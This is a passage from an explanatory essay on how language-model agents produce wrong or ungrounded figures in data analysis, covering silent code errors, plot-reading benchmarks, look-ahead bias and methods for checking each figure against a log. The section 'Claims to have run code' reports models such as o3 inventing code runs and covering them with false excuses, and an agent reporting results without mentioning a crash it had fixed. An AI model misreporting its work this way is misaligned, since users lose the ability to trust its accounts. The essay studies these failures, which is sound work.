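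This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of running code, because the models without code also had no data. They could only recall published statistics or guess. Dotter and Shao used that condition mainly to check whether the answers had leaked into the training text. The test shows that models can't make up for missing data by reasoning, but not how much of the improvement came from exact arithmetic. With only 35 tasks, one task changes a model's overall score by almost three percentage points.

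A model that uses code can still get a figure wrong, for example by ignoring survey weights. A survey reaches some groups more easily than others, so each respondent gets a weight, which is the number of people he or she represents. Suppose that two respondents with jobs have weights of 20 and 30, and one without a job has a weight of 150. Two of the three respondents (67%) have jobs, but they represent only 50 of 200 people, so the estimate for the population is 25%. A program that ignores the weights reports 67% without an error message. Choosing the right column depends partly on understanding what the columns mean, and Nigenda and colleagues found that poorly labelled variables and weak documentation lowered performance across models.

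Scores are lower when the data are messier. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* sets 54 questions that each require combining data from at least two databases. Each of five models tried every question 50 times, using database queries and Python. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, had a 38% chance of being right on a single attempt. No model had an estimated chance above 69% of being right at least once in 50 attempts, and on one of the 12 data sets, no model answered any question correctly. Yang, Lei and colleagues' *AIDABench* (2026) includes tasks such as answering questions, drawing charts and producing spreadsheets, and the models could also run Python. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 59.4 out of 100 on a single attempt and 70.8 when the best of three attempts counted.

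Both results are for models from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. Benchmark designers also choose difficult questions. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026), a benchmark built on government data, dropped every question for which code from four older models produced the same answer. On the remaining 211 sets of questions, it reports low accuracy even for the leading models in a group that included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores like these are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often an ordinary analysis goes wrong.

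### Code that runs and returns the wrong figure

Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, study silent failures in code, which are harder to notice than crashes because the output looks normal even though it rests on a false assumption. Their example is a file of the companies in the S&P 500 share index, in which each row has a date and a single string listing the codes of all the member companies, separated by commas. A program that expects one code per cell might take only the first code from each row. It would then produce a table of monthly returns for one company, labelled as returns for the index.

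Joins, which match the rows of one table with those of another, can fail in the same way. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* imitates company data by changing identifiers so that book 123 is "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in the other. A direct join then finds no matches, which is easy to notice. If only some identifiers had different formats, the join would drop those rows and return a total that is too low, which is harder to notice. Other questions need knowledge that the tables don't contain. For example, an analyst measuring how much a share price fluctuates has to use prices adjusted for share splits. When a company replaces each share with two, the unadjusted price halves overnight, and the program mistakes the split for a crash.

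Chen and Arifuzzaman tested whether agents at least warn the user about such hazards. They gave agents ten collections of raw data with known problems and scored the warnings separately from the correctness of the prepared data. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 74% of the relevant hazards on average, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned 85%. These averages include tasks whose instructions pointed to a particular hazard. Without such hints, Haiku mentioned 57%.

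How often the agents missed a hazard depended heavily on its kind. Sonnet mentioned a problem with units in all 19 runs, and Haiku failed to do so once. But when a file's format did not match its documentation, Sonnet missed the problem in 18 of 19 runs and Haiku in all 18. This contrast may not generalize, because each of the two hazards was scored in only one data set. Every task also ran at least once without separate documentation, so the agents may have had no fair chance to notice some of the mismatches.

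Haiku could have given many of the warnings it left out. When Chen and Arifuzzaman had it plan the task first and check the result afterwards, the share of hazards it mentioned rose from 74% to 90%, and from 57% to 74% where the instructions gave no hint. They attribute most of the accompanying improvement in task scores to the planning step and to more tolerant handling of badly formatted submissions, and only about 6% to corrections after the final check. The same additions did not help two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The scoring program detects warnings by keyword, so it doesn't measure how well an agent understood the problem it mentioned.

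*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) traced such errors from the plan to the written conclusion, using a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease. The researchers at University College London had the original data and program, so they knew what each result should be. They did 27 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, using three versions of the software and three levels of instruction. The agent had to carry out the analysis in 18 of the runs, and 17 of those produced results.

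The table compares some of the agent's figures with the published analysis. A hazard ratio of 1.434 means that eyes that could read five more letters at the start reached good vision at 1.434 times the rate. Concordance measures how well the statistical model ranks eyes by how soon they reach the outcome, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Result | Published analysis | Agent | What went wrong |
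|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes included | 5,978 | 5,794 | The code excluded eyes exactly on a limit |
| Hazard ratio | 1.434 | 1.260 | The code included the number of injections, which the plan ruled out |
| Hazard ratio | 1.434 per five letters | 1.075 per letter | An unusual unit, though 1.075⁵ is about 1.44 |
| Concordance | 0.749 | 0.867 | The code split the follow-up period into too many intervals |

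The last error is especially misleading because it makes the analysis look better than the original. The data had 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, but readers could not have detected the error from the reported result. In the same run, the agent also reversed another finding, reporting that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time. It called this paradoxical but still presented it as a result.

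A good plan did not guarantee correct code. One of the two best plans explicitly excluded the number of injections, but the agent's code included it. The least detailed plan led to the right number of eyes. When the researchers supplied a detailed plan, most runs selected the right eyes, but several still included the number of injections, although the plan excluded it and gave the reason. Seven of the nine runs in which the agent wrote its own plan arrived at 5,794 eyes, so a user who reran the analysis as a check would probably have got the same wrong number again.

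The routes can also disagree, as they did on the number of eyes. In separate sessions without any files, the researchers asked the same model about the published study. It gave the correct number, 5,978, from memory or from a web search, which they could not rule out. In the analysis, it reported 5,794, the number its code had returned. This grounded number was wrong, but it was more useful for finding the fault because a reader could trace it to the line of code that excluded 184 eyes.

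None of the original runs tested the statistical model's assumptions about the data, some of which did not hold. When later told to test them, the agent did so in 17 of 18 runs. As with Haiku's missing warnings, the agent could do the check but rarely did it unprompted. The study covers one model and one data set that people had already cleaned, so its error rates may not apply elsewhere.

### Claims to have run code

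All these errors occur in code that actually ran. In April 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, reported that a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In some conversations, it claimed to have used its own laptop. In one case, o3 gave the user a large, supposedly prime number that it claimed to have generated and tested in Python. When the user objected that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake and did not admit that no code had run.

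Transluce offered several possible explanations. One is similar to Kalai and colleagues' argument that scoring rewards guessing. Another is that a model trained with a code tool may keep writing as if it had one even when it doesn't. OpenAI's software also removed o3's earlier reasoning from the conversation before each new turn. If the user asked how o3 had obtained a number, it no longer had that reasoning and had to make up an account, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for 36 + 59.

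OpenAI tested o3 on facts about people and found that it made more claims overall than its predecessor, o1, and therefore more correct and more false ones. This might explain some invented facts, but not why a model would describe a program that never ran. Halstead and Westover saw similar behaviour in o3-mini, a smaller model, which sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it couldn't do. They report that its written reasoning often showed deliberate deception. They suggest the cause may be deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before answering, and propose experiments to test this against other explanations. But written reasoning is not a reliable record of what a model computed, so it can't settle the question alone.

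The problem continued in the released version of o3. One user quoted in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, on the blog thezvi, caught it inventing clearly false facts three times in about ten hours of use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also fabricated tool calls when Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani took its tools away, although Gurram's results show that the surrounding software can cause false reports too.

False reports seem to be much rarer when the model has working tools. In the medical study, the agent's written results matched the output of its code in nearly all runs. In one exception, the agent's program crashed. The agent corrected it, ran it again and reported the new results without mentioning the crash or the correction. The figures came from a real calculation, but a reader who ran the original program would get an error.

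## When the data contradict what the model expects

An agent can run the right code, get the right output and still describe it wrongly, because its description also depends on what the model's training led it to expect. The output and the expectation usually agree. When a model plots diamond prices against weights, for example, the points rise to the right, as the training text would suggest. A correct description therefore doesn't show whether the model relied on the plot or on its training. To tell which, researchers have to give it data that contradict the expectation.

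### How an expectation can outweigh the evidence

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat such a conflict as a competition between two lines of reasoning. In their account, a model picks out a cue in the prompt, associates it with a task and answers accordingly. One cue leads to the answer that the prompt supports. Another, more common in the training text, leads to a familiar answer, which they call a shortcut. The probability of an answer y to a prompt z is then a weighted average over all pairs of a cue k and a task t:

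P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) · P(y | z; k, t)

Suppose the shortcut has 70% of the weight and produces the familiar, wrong answer 90% of the time. The other line of reasoning has 30% of the weight and produces that answer 10% of the time. The model then gives the wrong answer 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), although it has all the information it needs for the right one.

Hu and colleagues tested this idea on questions that involve no data analysis. In one set of 2,925 questions, most of each description fits two similar scientists, but one added fact rules out one of them. They tested eight combinations of model and reasoning setting without web search or other tools. When the questions offered only the two names as answers, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models made many errors even when they could correctly give the relevant facts about both scientists if asked separately.

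Another 500 questions concern everyday choices in which the tempting option can't work. One might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, even though the distance is short enough to walk. Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6% of these questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%.

Both tests show that a model can have the right information and still give the familiar answer. But the formal account explains less than it seems to, because it assumes that nothing in the prompt changes how the model weighs the two candidates. The more common one therefore wins largely by assumption. That assumption presumably doesn't hold for a model that fails on only 2.5% of the questions, since such a model is presumably using the decisive fact.

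### Plots of altered data

Posit, a company that makes software for data analysis, noticed the same conflict while building agents that draw and interpret plots. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, introduced a test called bluffbench. The model writes code for a plot, receives the image and describes what it shows. The test has three conditions:

- Tampered data ("mocked"): the researchers secretly alter a well-known data set, so that a familiar relationship changes.
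- Suggestive names ("intuitive"): the data are new, but the names suggest a relationship that the values don't have.
- Generic names ("baseline"): the columns have names such as x and y, which suggest nothing.

Couch and Altman altered mtcars, a well-known data set about car models that comes with the programming language R. They replaced each car's horsepower with the highest horsepower in the data minus its own. If the highest value were 300, a car with 250 horsepower would get 50, and one with 100 would get 200. In the resulting plot, fuel efficiency rises with horsepower. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described the usual decline instead, and two of them called it clear.

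The tampered condition had 11 such data sets, and each model tried each of them three times. Couch and Altman set up 13 more data sets with suggestive names, again with three attempts each. One gives the weekly study time and exam scores of 75 students. Most students scored around 60 to 70 however long they studied, but those who studied for 20 to 25 hours scored far higher. An analyst would want to know whether this was a data error or perhaps a special study programme. In the published excerpts, all three models noticed the high scores, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also said that more study went with slightly better scores on average, although study time and scores were essentially uncorrelated.

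The three models scored 50–65% on data with suggestive names and 67–85% on data with generic names. On tampered data, all three scored in the single digits according to the company's later summary, but a chart in the same post shows 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Poor vision would be a simpler explanation than expectations. *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026) tested this explanation on newer models, using plots with generic names. In a further test, the models did not write the code and received only the finished image.

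| Model | Generic names, model writes the code | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |

The generic plots included negative correlations, so these models could recognise a downward trend. But when the researchers inverted the prices in a well-known diamond data set so that larger diamonds cost less, none of the three models ever reported the negative relationship. Claude Opus 4.5 described a "strong positive relationship" between weight and price, which is true of diamonds in general but contradicted the plot in the session.

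A different fault appeared when Altman and Couch tested Gemini 3 Pro. It often invented a data set and plotted that instead of the data it had received, so they don't think its scores reflect its ability to read plots.

### Attempts to make the model report the plot

Posit found that the simplest remedy, telling the model to look at the plot and set aside prior knowledge, made little difference. Altman and Couch then tried several stronger measures.

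With the memo prompt, the model first wrote itself a private note describing the visible pattern, as if it knew nothing about the subject and could not read the axis labels, and then interpreted the plot. This raised accuracy on data with suggestive names to 92%. Extended thinking, which gave Claude Opus 4.5 up to 2,000 tokens to reason before answering, also helped somewhat with suggestive names when combined with the memo. The memo did not help with tampered data, and none of the measures tried on Claude Opus 4.5 raised its score on those data above about 10%.

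The researchers also used a second copy of the model as an intermediary, which viewed the plot and described the visible pattern to the main model. This copy had no access to the conversation and ignored the axis labels. Its descriptions were fairly accurate. In one session, it correctly described the falling diamond prices, but the main model still reported that prices rose. This is better evidence against poor vision as the explanation than the generic plots, because it comes from the same image that the main model got wrong.

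Some doubt about a surprising description is reasonable. Suppose a model's training leads it to assign rising prices 99 times the probability of falling ones, and descriptions of plots are right 95% of the time. A description of falling prices multiplies the odds of a fall by 0.95/0.05, or 19, but a rise is still about five times as likely. A careful analyst would look at the plot again or tell the user that it conflicts with what is known about diamonds. The model instead said that the plot showed the expected trend.

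Finally, Altman and Couch put the second copy's description at the start of the main model's own answer, a technique called prefilling. Scores rose, but mostly because the grader credited the inserted text, which the model often went on to contradict.

A model that always ignored context would read plots better but analyse data worse. An analyst has to know that a column is in kilograms, or that a patient can't be 200 years old, and needs expectations to recognise a surprise. Altman and Couch therefore want a model to revise its expectations when the plot is sound and to question the plot when it may not be. They add that real users rarely try to trick a model, and that a model told about the altered diamonds is more likely to describe them accurately.

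### Newer models and a harder test

*LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, June 2026) reported a large improvement. The table lists each model that set a new record on tampered data.

| Model | Released | Score on tampered data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
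| Gemma 4 26B A4B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

If the later runs kept the original 11 data sets and three attempts at each, every score covers 33 answers, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro got 3 right and Claude Fable 5 got 24. The overall rise is too large to be chance, but the last step, from 67% to 73%, is only two answers. Claude Fable 5's score may also understate its ability, because almost all its failures came on samples that triggered a biology filter, which hands the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Couch and Altman expect any human data scientist to score close to 100%.

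They also describe bluffbench as artificial. The model has a single tool and by default no system prompt (the standing instructions that developers normally give it), and the user mentions the plot in the first message. Newer models may also have seen the published test during training. The software around the model can affect results too. On data with suggestive names, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better inside Posit's own agent than in the bare test, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did about the same. Posit has a commercial interest in that comparison, and the code that assembles the agent's instructions is not open source.

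In July 2026, Posit reported trying to trick the newer models in longer and more realistic sessions. Suggestive names mostly no longer fooled them. The researchers then reversed the trick by asking the models to alter the data and secretly showing them a plot of the original relationship. The models reliably remarked that the plot looked unaltered. These results make it less likely that the models had simply memorised the first test.

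Posit therefore built bluffbench2 around faults that are harder to see. The agent can run R code in a session that keeps its data between steps. It first handles a few routine requests for tables and plots, and the user's short messages come with automatic reminders and other clutter, as in commercial coding agents. Then the user asks for a plot of data with a subtle fault, such as readings from a stuck sensor, rows duplicated by a bad join or values in different units. In one example, someone has filled in the cholesterol values from one study site by calculation, so a few points lie exactly on a straight line while the rest are scattered.

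The model gets a full point if it mentions the fault unprompted and half a point if it does so only after a question such as "what do you see in the plot?" The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. Posit does not seem to have published scores for models released since then.

A low score could mean that the model doesn't see the fault, or that it sees the fault but doesn't mention it. Posit thinks limited perception is the main problem, because models reliably mentioned the faults when the researchers made them slightly more obvious. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, consistently noticed a cluster of points in an earlier version of the test, where the cluster was slightly denser. The scoring rule also supports this view. Even if every success had earned only half a point, a model that scored 16% would have mentioned the fault in at most 32% of cases. In the other 68% or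 more, it didn't mention the fault even when asked directly what it saw.

The models sometimes added a fitted line and a confidence band to their plots without being asked, and were then much less likely to detect the fault. A fitted line summarises the points and can hide a pattern that doesn't match it. But the models chose when to add lines, so the plots with and without them may have differed in other ways.

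### Forecasts about a past the model remembers

The model's expectation produces a wrong answer in the diamond test, but in tests of financial forecasting it can produce answers that are right for the wrong reason. Analysts often test a forecasting method on historical data, which is called backtesting. They might show a model a headline about a company from July 2020 and ask whether the company's share price will rise the next day. If the training text contains later reports of what happened, the model can answer from memory. This is called look-ahead bias, and it makes the method seem better than it would be at predicting events that haven't happened yet.

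Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured this memory in Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data end in December 2023. They gave the model only a company's name, its stock-market code and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". The measure, which they call lookahead propensity or LAP, is the total probability that the model gives to the two directions:

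LAP = P(up) + P(down)

For example, the photography company Kodak announced on 28 July 2020 that it would receive a government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for drugs. Its share price rose by about 318% during the next day's trading. Given only the company and the date of that trading day, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If it also predicts a rise when given the original headline, nobody can tell whether the prediction came from interpreting the headline or recalling the result.

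A high LAP shows only that the model commits to a direction, so Gao and colleagues also checked whether the direction was informative. The model was given no news, yet the direction it recalled helped to predict the actual return in the half of cases with higher LAP, though not in the other half. Across 7,806 queries about 2024, after the training data ended, LAP never exceeded 0.0001.

To find out whether this memory affects forecasts, they had the model rate 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the company's share price. On average, each step up in the rating went with a return on the next day that was 0.21 percentage points higher. They then let the size of this effect depend on LAP and estimated

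effect of one step = 0.141 + 0.162 × LAP

The effect is 0.141 points where the model remembers nothing and 0.303 points where it is sure of the outcome. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP, about 0.41, adds 0.067 points, which is 32% of the average effect. This percentage describes how much larger a rating's effect appears when the model remembers more, not how much of the model's success is due to memory. In another test, where the model used transcripts of calls with investors to predict companies' investment two quarters later, the corresponding increase was 12%.

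Part of the 32% may have another cause. Average LAP for share prices peaked in 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile. When prices move more, a correct reading of a headline goes with a larger return, even if the model remembers nothing. Gao and colleagues report that LAP no longer significantly influenced the effect in 2024, but that check is weak because LAP was so close to zero that year that it hardly varied. The headline ratings still predicted returns in 2024, by 0.436 points per step, which is more informative because it shows that the model could get useful information from headlines about days it could not remember.

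Hiding names and dates or telling the model to avoid hindsight may not be enough to prevent the bias. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) compared such measures on 11 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model traded an S&P 500 index fund, once over 2010–2020, which its training data covered, and once in 2025, which it did not. Memory of the earlier period could make the wrong models look best, so the researchers ranked the models by their returns relative to risk in each period and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement.

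| Measure applied in 2010–2020 | Agreement with the 2025 ranking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.779 |
| Names hidden | 0.547 |
| Stronger instruction against hindsight | 0.482 |
| Memory subtracted | 0.846 |

The last measure adapts a decoding method that gives the context more weight. It lowers the probability of outputs that would be likely from the model's training alone, and lowers it further where the model seems more confident in what it learned.

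The same method made some models look much less successful at trading a single company's shares. Qwen2.5-14B started with $100,000 in 2010, traded Nvidia shares and finished 2020 with $1,089,000, but with only $237,000 when its memory was subtracted. Across five very large companies, the method reduced this model's final holdings by an average of 45%. For one small company, whose history the model probably knows less well, it reduced them by only 0.9%. For trading in 2025, the method did not change the results for three of the five large companies.

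The unchanged results for 2025 are weaker evidence than they look, because the method is designed to switch off when the model shows little sign of remembering. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much memory contributed to any of these results, so a lower return could partly reflect worse decisions. They used one random seed per condition and gave the models only summaries of past prices.

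### Values that the session has replaced

A model's expectations can also come from earlier in the session. Suppose a user first gives June revenue as 118 and later corrects it to 108. Second-quarter revenue then totals 333, up 11.0% from the first quarter, but a model that still uses the old value answers 343, up 14.3%. A reader could trace 118 to the session, but the user has withdrawn that figure.

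*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) studies this fault, which psychologists call proactive interference in human memory. The model read a long list that repeatedly gave new values to 46 labels, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each label got between 3 and 400 values, mixed in with those of the other labels. The model then had to give the last value listed for each label, which required little searching.

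Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points, whether from 5 to 10 values or from 100 to 200. The largest models were still fairly accurate at 400 values per label, while accuracy had dropped to zero for all but one of the medium-sized models.

The errors also changed in kind as the list grew. When it was short, models tended to give a value from just before the latest one. As it got longer, they gave much older values, and eventually they often gave values that had never appeared in it. Over a long session, a model could therefore go from reporting outdated figures to inventing them. However, Wang and Sun used words, so their rates may not apply to numbers in a table.

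To test whether longer input alone explained the decline, the researchers kept the list the same and changed only the number of labels the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when reporting two labels, but less than 5% right when reporting all 46. Wang and Sun conclude that interference limits accuracy independently of input length. But reporting 46 labels also required a longer answer, and the number of competing values per label did not change. Input length is therefore not the whole explanation, but the experiment does not establish that interference accounts for the rest. In a comparison of 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better, while the maximum input length a model could accept made no significant difference.

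Telling the models to forget earlier values barely helped, and their errors then clustered around the values just before the instruction. Models that reason step by step generally did no better than comparable models that don't. Accuracy did improve when the researchers inserted a made-up exchange in which a user asks for the current values and the assistant answers, followed by a new request with the rest of the list. With this apparent break between tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate at 150 values per label as it had otherwise been at 30 to 45.

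Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025, and newer models may do much better, as they do with surprising plots. The trick also makes the model attend less to everything before the break, but an analyst often still needs an old value, for example to explain that the correction for June lowered quarterly growth from 14.3% to 11.0%.

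## Tying answers to the data and results of the session

A model can report an outdated total after the user has corrected June's revenue, or invent a total when June's revenue is missing. Grounding methods try to prevent both errors by tying each figure in an answer to the session context. They range from simple changes to what the model reads to more involved changes in how developers train it. These methods make ungrounded figures less common but don't eliminate them, so it also helps to have a program check the finished answer.

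### Instructions, data and references

The weakest method is an instruction such as "use only the supplied data". It can be used with any model at no cost, but it relies on the model to judge which of its figures come from the data. Models can misjudge their own methods, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it added numbers. Posit's similar instruction for reading plots made little difference.

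The next method is to put the information the model needs in its context, since no instruction can make up for its absence. For the revenue question, that means the monthly entries, the definition of the second quarter as April to June, and the rule that a total needs all three months. The software around the model can also run standard calculations first and add the results, such as "April and May: 225. Second-quarter total: unavailable, because June is missing." The model can then copy this statement instead of making up a number. If there is too much material to supply at once, the software can search it for each question and add only the relevant passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

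However, models don't always copy what they receive. Li and Liu's finance-tuned model added invented amounts to the summary even though the passage was in its context. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model given a deliberately altered drug dosage sometimes "corrected" it to another value.

A stronger requirement is for the model to give a reference for each figure, such as a table cell or the output of a particular piece of code. In SymGen, one of the methods that Solatorio discusses, the model includes references to data fields in its text, which makes the answer easier for people to check. But the model writes the references as text too, so it can cite the right database and still state that the Philippine economy grew by 6% in 2024 when the database gives 5.7%. Readers may trust that figure more because of the citation.

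### Giving the context more weight

Developers can also change how the software picks each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for every token, once with the context and once with only the question. It then favours tokens that the context makes more likely. A model first gives each possible token y a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Context-aware decoding combines the two sets of scores:

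softmax[(1 + α) · logit(y | context, question) − α · logit(y | question)]

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies p(y | context, question) by

(p(y | context, question) / p(y | question))^α

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the session supports a second-quarter total of 343, but the model has memorized 352 from a company announcement. Suppose also that each total is a single token and that no other tokens are possible. With the session in its context, the model assigns a probability of 40% to 343 and 60% to 352. Without it, the probabilities are 5% and 95%. The context makes 343 eight times as likely, so the formula raises its probability from 40% to 70% at α = 0.5 and to 89% at α = 1.

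Shi and colleagues tested the method on two older models, using questions with a supporting document in which they had replaced the right answer with a random one of the same kind. A faithful model should give the replacement. LLaMA-30B did so for 9.6% of the questions with ordinary decoding and still only 37.7% with α = 1. On the original documents, its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%, but the largest FLAN-T5 model, which had already trained on these questions, lost 3 points.

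The formula can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% without context, and a loosely related passage lowers this to 60%. Without the formula, the model would still choose the right answer. But the passage has raised the wrong answer's probability fourfold, from 10% to 40%, and the formula amplifies this change. At α = 1, it lowers the right answer's probability to 20%.

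*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives examples of context-aware decoding changing correct answers to wrong ones. One question asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model correctly named Michael Gambon, both without context and with a passage that confirmed the answer. Context-aware decoding and two later variants changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor.

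Ordinary decoding can fail in a similar way when a passage contains a figure close to the right one. One model correctly dated the United States' normalisation of relations with China to 1 January 1979, but answered 1978 when given a passage that mentioned an announcement in 1978. Tao and Agrawal found that three open models and two of OpenAI's, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.2, lost accuracy in this way. They had selected questions that the models already answered correctly, so accuracy could only fall, and the size of the loss doesn't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

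The remedy compares each token's probabilities with and without the context. If the context hardly changes them and the model is confident without it, the software uses the model's answer from memory. Otherwise it uses the context, or the formula when the model is unsure. This suits general-knowledge questions better than data analysis, where an answer from memory is ungrounded even if it is true.

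Context-aware decoding has two further limits for someone analysing a table. It needs the model's scores for every token, which the two OpenAI models don't expose to outside users. It also doesn't distinguish a value that appears in the context from one that merely fits it. Without the revenue table, 340 is no more likely than many other numbers. Once the model has read five monthly values around 105, 340 becomes one of the most plausible totals, so the formula may favour this invented figure too.

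### Training without names

The most drastic method is to prevent the model from learning the facts it might later recall. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced names of people, places, organisations and products in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON74. Each name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, so the model can still learn how sentences about a person fit together. But it can't connect what it learns with a particular person. When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and the supplied documents in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

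For comparison, they trained standard models of the same design on the same text with the names left in. The table gives results for one pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. In the second to fifth rows, the models received passages from a search of Wikipedia. In the last row, the models decided whether to search.

| | Standard model | Trained without names |
|---|---|---|
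| Facts recalled from memory (LAMA) | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Score on Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Score on TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Score on FEVER, a test of checking claims | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| Declined to answer, Natural Questions | 11% | 19% |
| Unsupported answers, Natural Questions | 21.5% | 13.2% |

The model trained without names could answer almost nothing from memory but made better use of the passages. It also did better when the search missed the passage containing the answer, scoring 62.7 against 54.3. About one in eight of its answers still had no support in the passages it retrieved.

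It is unclear whether these gains would carry over to large commercial models. The largest model in the study had 3 billion parameters, no model was trained on more than 20 billion tokens, and Cohen and colleagues tuned each one separately for each test. The method also seems to require training from scratch. When they applied it to a model already trained on ordinary text, accuracy from memory fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%.

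A more basic limit for quantitative work is that Cohen and colleagues left numbers and dates in the training text. A model trained this way could not recall a particular company's revenue, but it would still learn what revenue figures usually look like, which is enough to produce a plausible figure such as "340".

### Checking each figure against a log

A program outside the model can check the finished answer, however the model produced it. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, published a design for such a check. The software gives each value it retrieves from a database an identifier, which the model must attach to the number when it uses the value. The software that displays the answer then compares the number with the retrieved value and marks it as verified only if they match. Only the display software can add this mark, so the model can't produce it by writing "verified" or a tick.

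Solatorio's design covers values taken directly from a database and leaves calculated ones to future work. With a log of executed code, the same idea extends to data analysis:

1. Give every loaded value and every result of executed code an identifier. Record its value, its unit, a description and, for a result, the code that produced it.
2. Tell the model to attach an identifier to each figure in its answer. If it derives a figure from several values, it attaches a formula made of their identifiers.
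3. Use an ordinary program to extract every number from the answer, including percentages and numbers written as words.
4. Look up each identifier or recompute each formula, and convert the result to the unit used in the answer.
5. Round the result to as many decimals as the answer shows, and compare.
6. Flag every figure that doesn't match, or whose identifier is missing or unknown.

For the revenue table, the log might contain these entries:

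| Identifier | Description | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d4 | April revenue | 110 |
| d5 | May revenue | 115 |
| d6 | June revenue | missing |
| r1 | Code: April + May | 225 |
| r2 | Code: January + February | 204 |

The check then treats some possible answers as follows:

| Answer | Source attached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Second-quarter revenue was 340." | None | Flagged |
| "Second-quarter revenue was 340." | d4 + d5 + d6 | Flagged, since d6 has no value |
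| "April and May beat January and February by 12.3%." | r1 / r2 − 1 | Flagged, since the result is 10.3% |
| "Second-quarter revenue was 225." | r1 | Passes |
| "Revenue was stable." | None | Passes, since there is no number to check |

The check catches "340" whether the model leaves out the source or attaches a false one. It would also flag a total of 352 recalled from a company announcement, even if that total was correct. But "second-quarter revenue was 225" passes, because 225 is a real result and only its label is wrong. Solatorio's design also misses wrong labels. Its records include the country, the year and the name of the statistic, but it compares only the number and its unit.

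One partial remedy is to display the log's description next to each figure, so that a reader who sees "second-quarter revenue" can also see "April + May". Another is to have a second language model compare the sentence with the description. This could catch more wrong labels, but that model can make mistakes too.

Identifiers matter to the check because a program that accepts any matching value will accept some invented figures by chance. If the log held 200 different whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, a random whole number from that range would match one of them a fifth of the time. The log also has to mark withdrawn values. If the user corrects June from 118 to 108 and the old entry remains valid, the outdated total of 343 still passes the check.

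Rounding also needs care. Solatorio's rule rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the rule allows rounding to whole numbers, an answer of 6.4% would pass when the true value is 5.7%, because both round to 6. Rounding only the logged value, as in step 5, prevents this. A rule that requires an exact match would flag even correctly rounded answers. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database gave Philippine growth as 5.69201612823412%, the model sensibly wrote 5.69%, and the software displayed a warning.

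Solatorio also allows a tolerance for words such as "about". With a tolerance of 1%, the check would accept "about 340" for the earlier estimate of 337.5, because the range runs from 334.1 to 340.9. Accepting it is reasonable if the answer also includes a note that June is assumed, but the check doesn't test for that.

Solatorio proves formally that the program gives a number the mark only if it matches a record. The proofs follow almost directly from how the program works. No one has yet systematically tested how reliably models attach identifiers. If a model often omits them, the software will flag many correct figures, and users may start to ignore the warnings.

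A wrong answer can also pass every step. The medical agent's count of 5,794 eyes would have passed because it was the actual output of faulty code. The false descriptions of plots in bluffbench could have passed because a sentence such as "prices rise with weight" contains no number. And a model trained against the check could learn to print 340 from a line of code so that the number gets an identifier.

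### Questions that the documents can't answer

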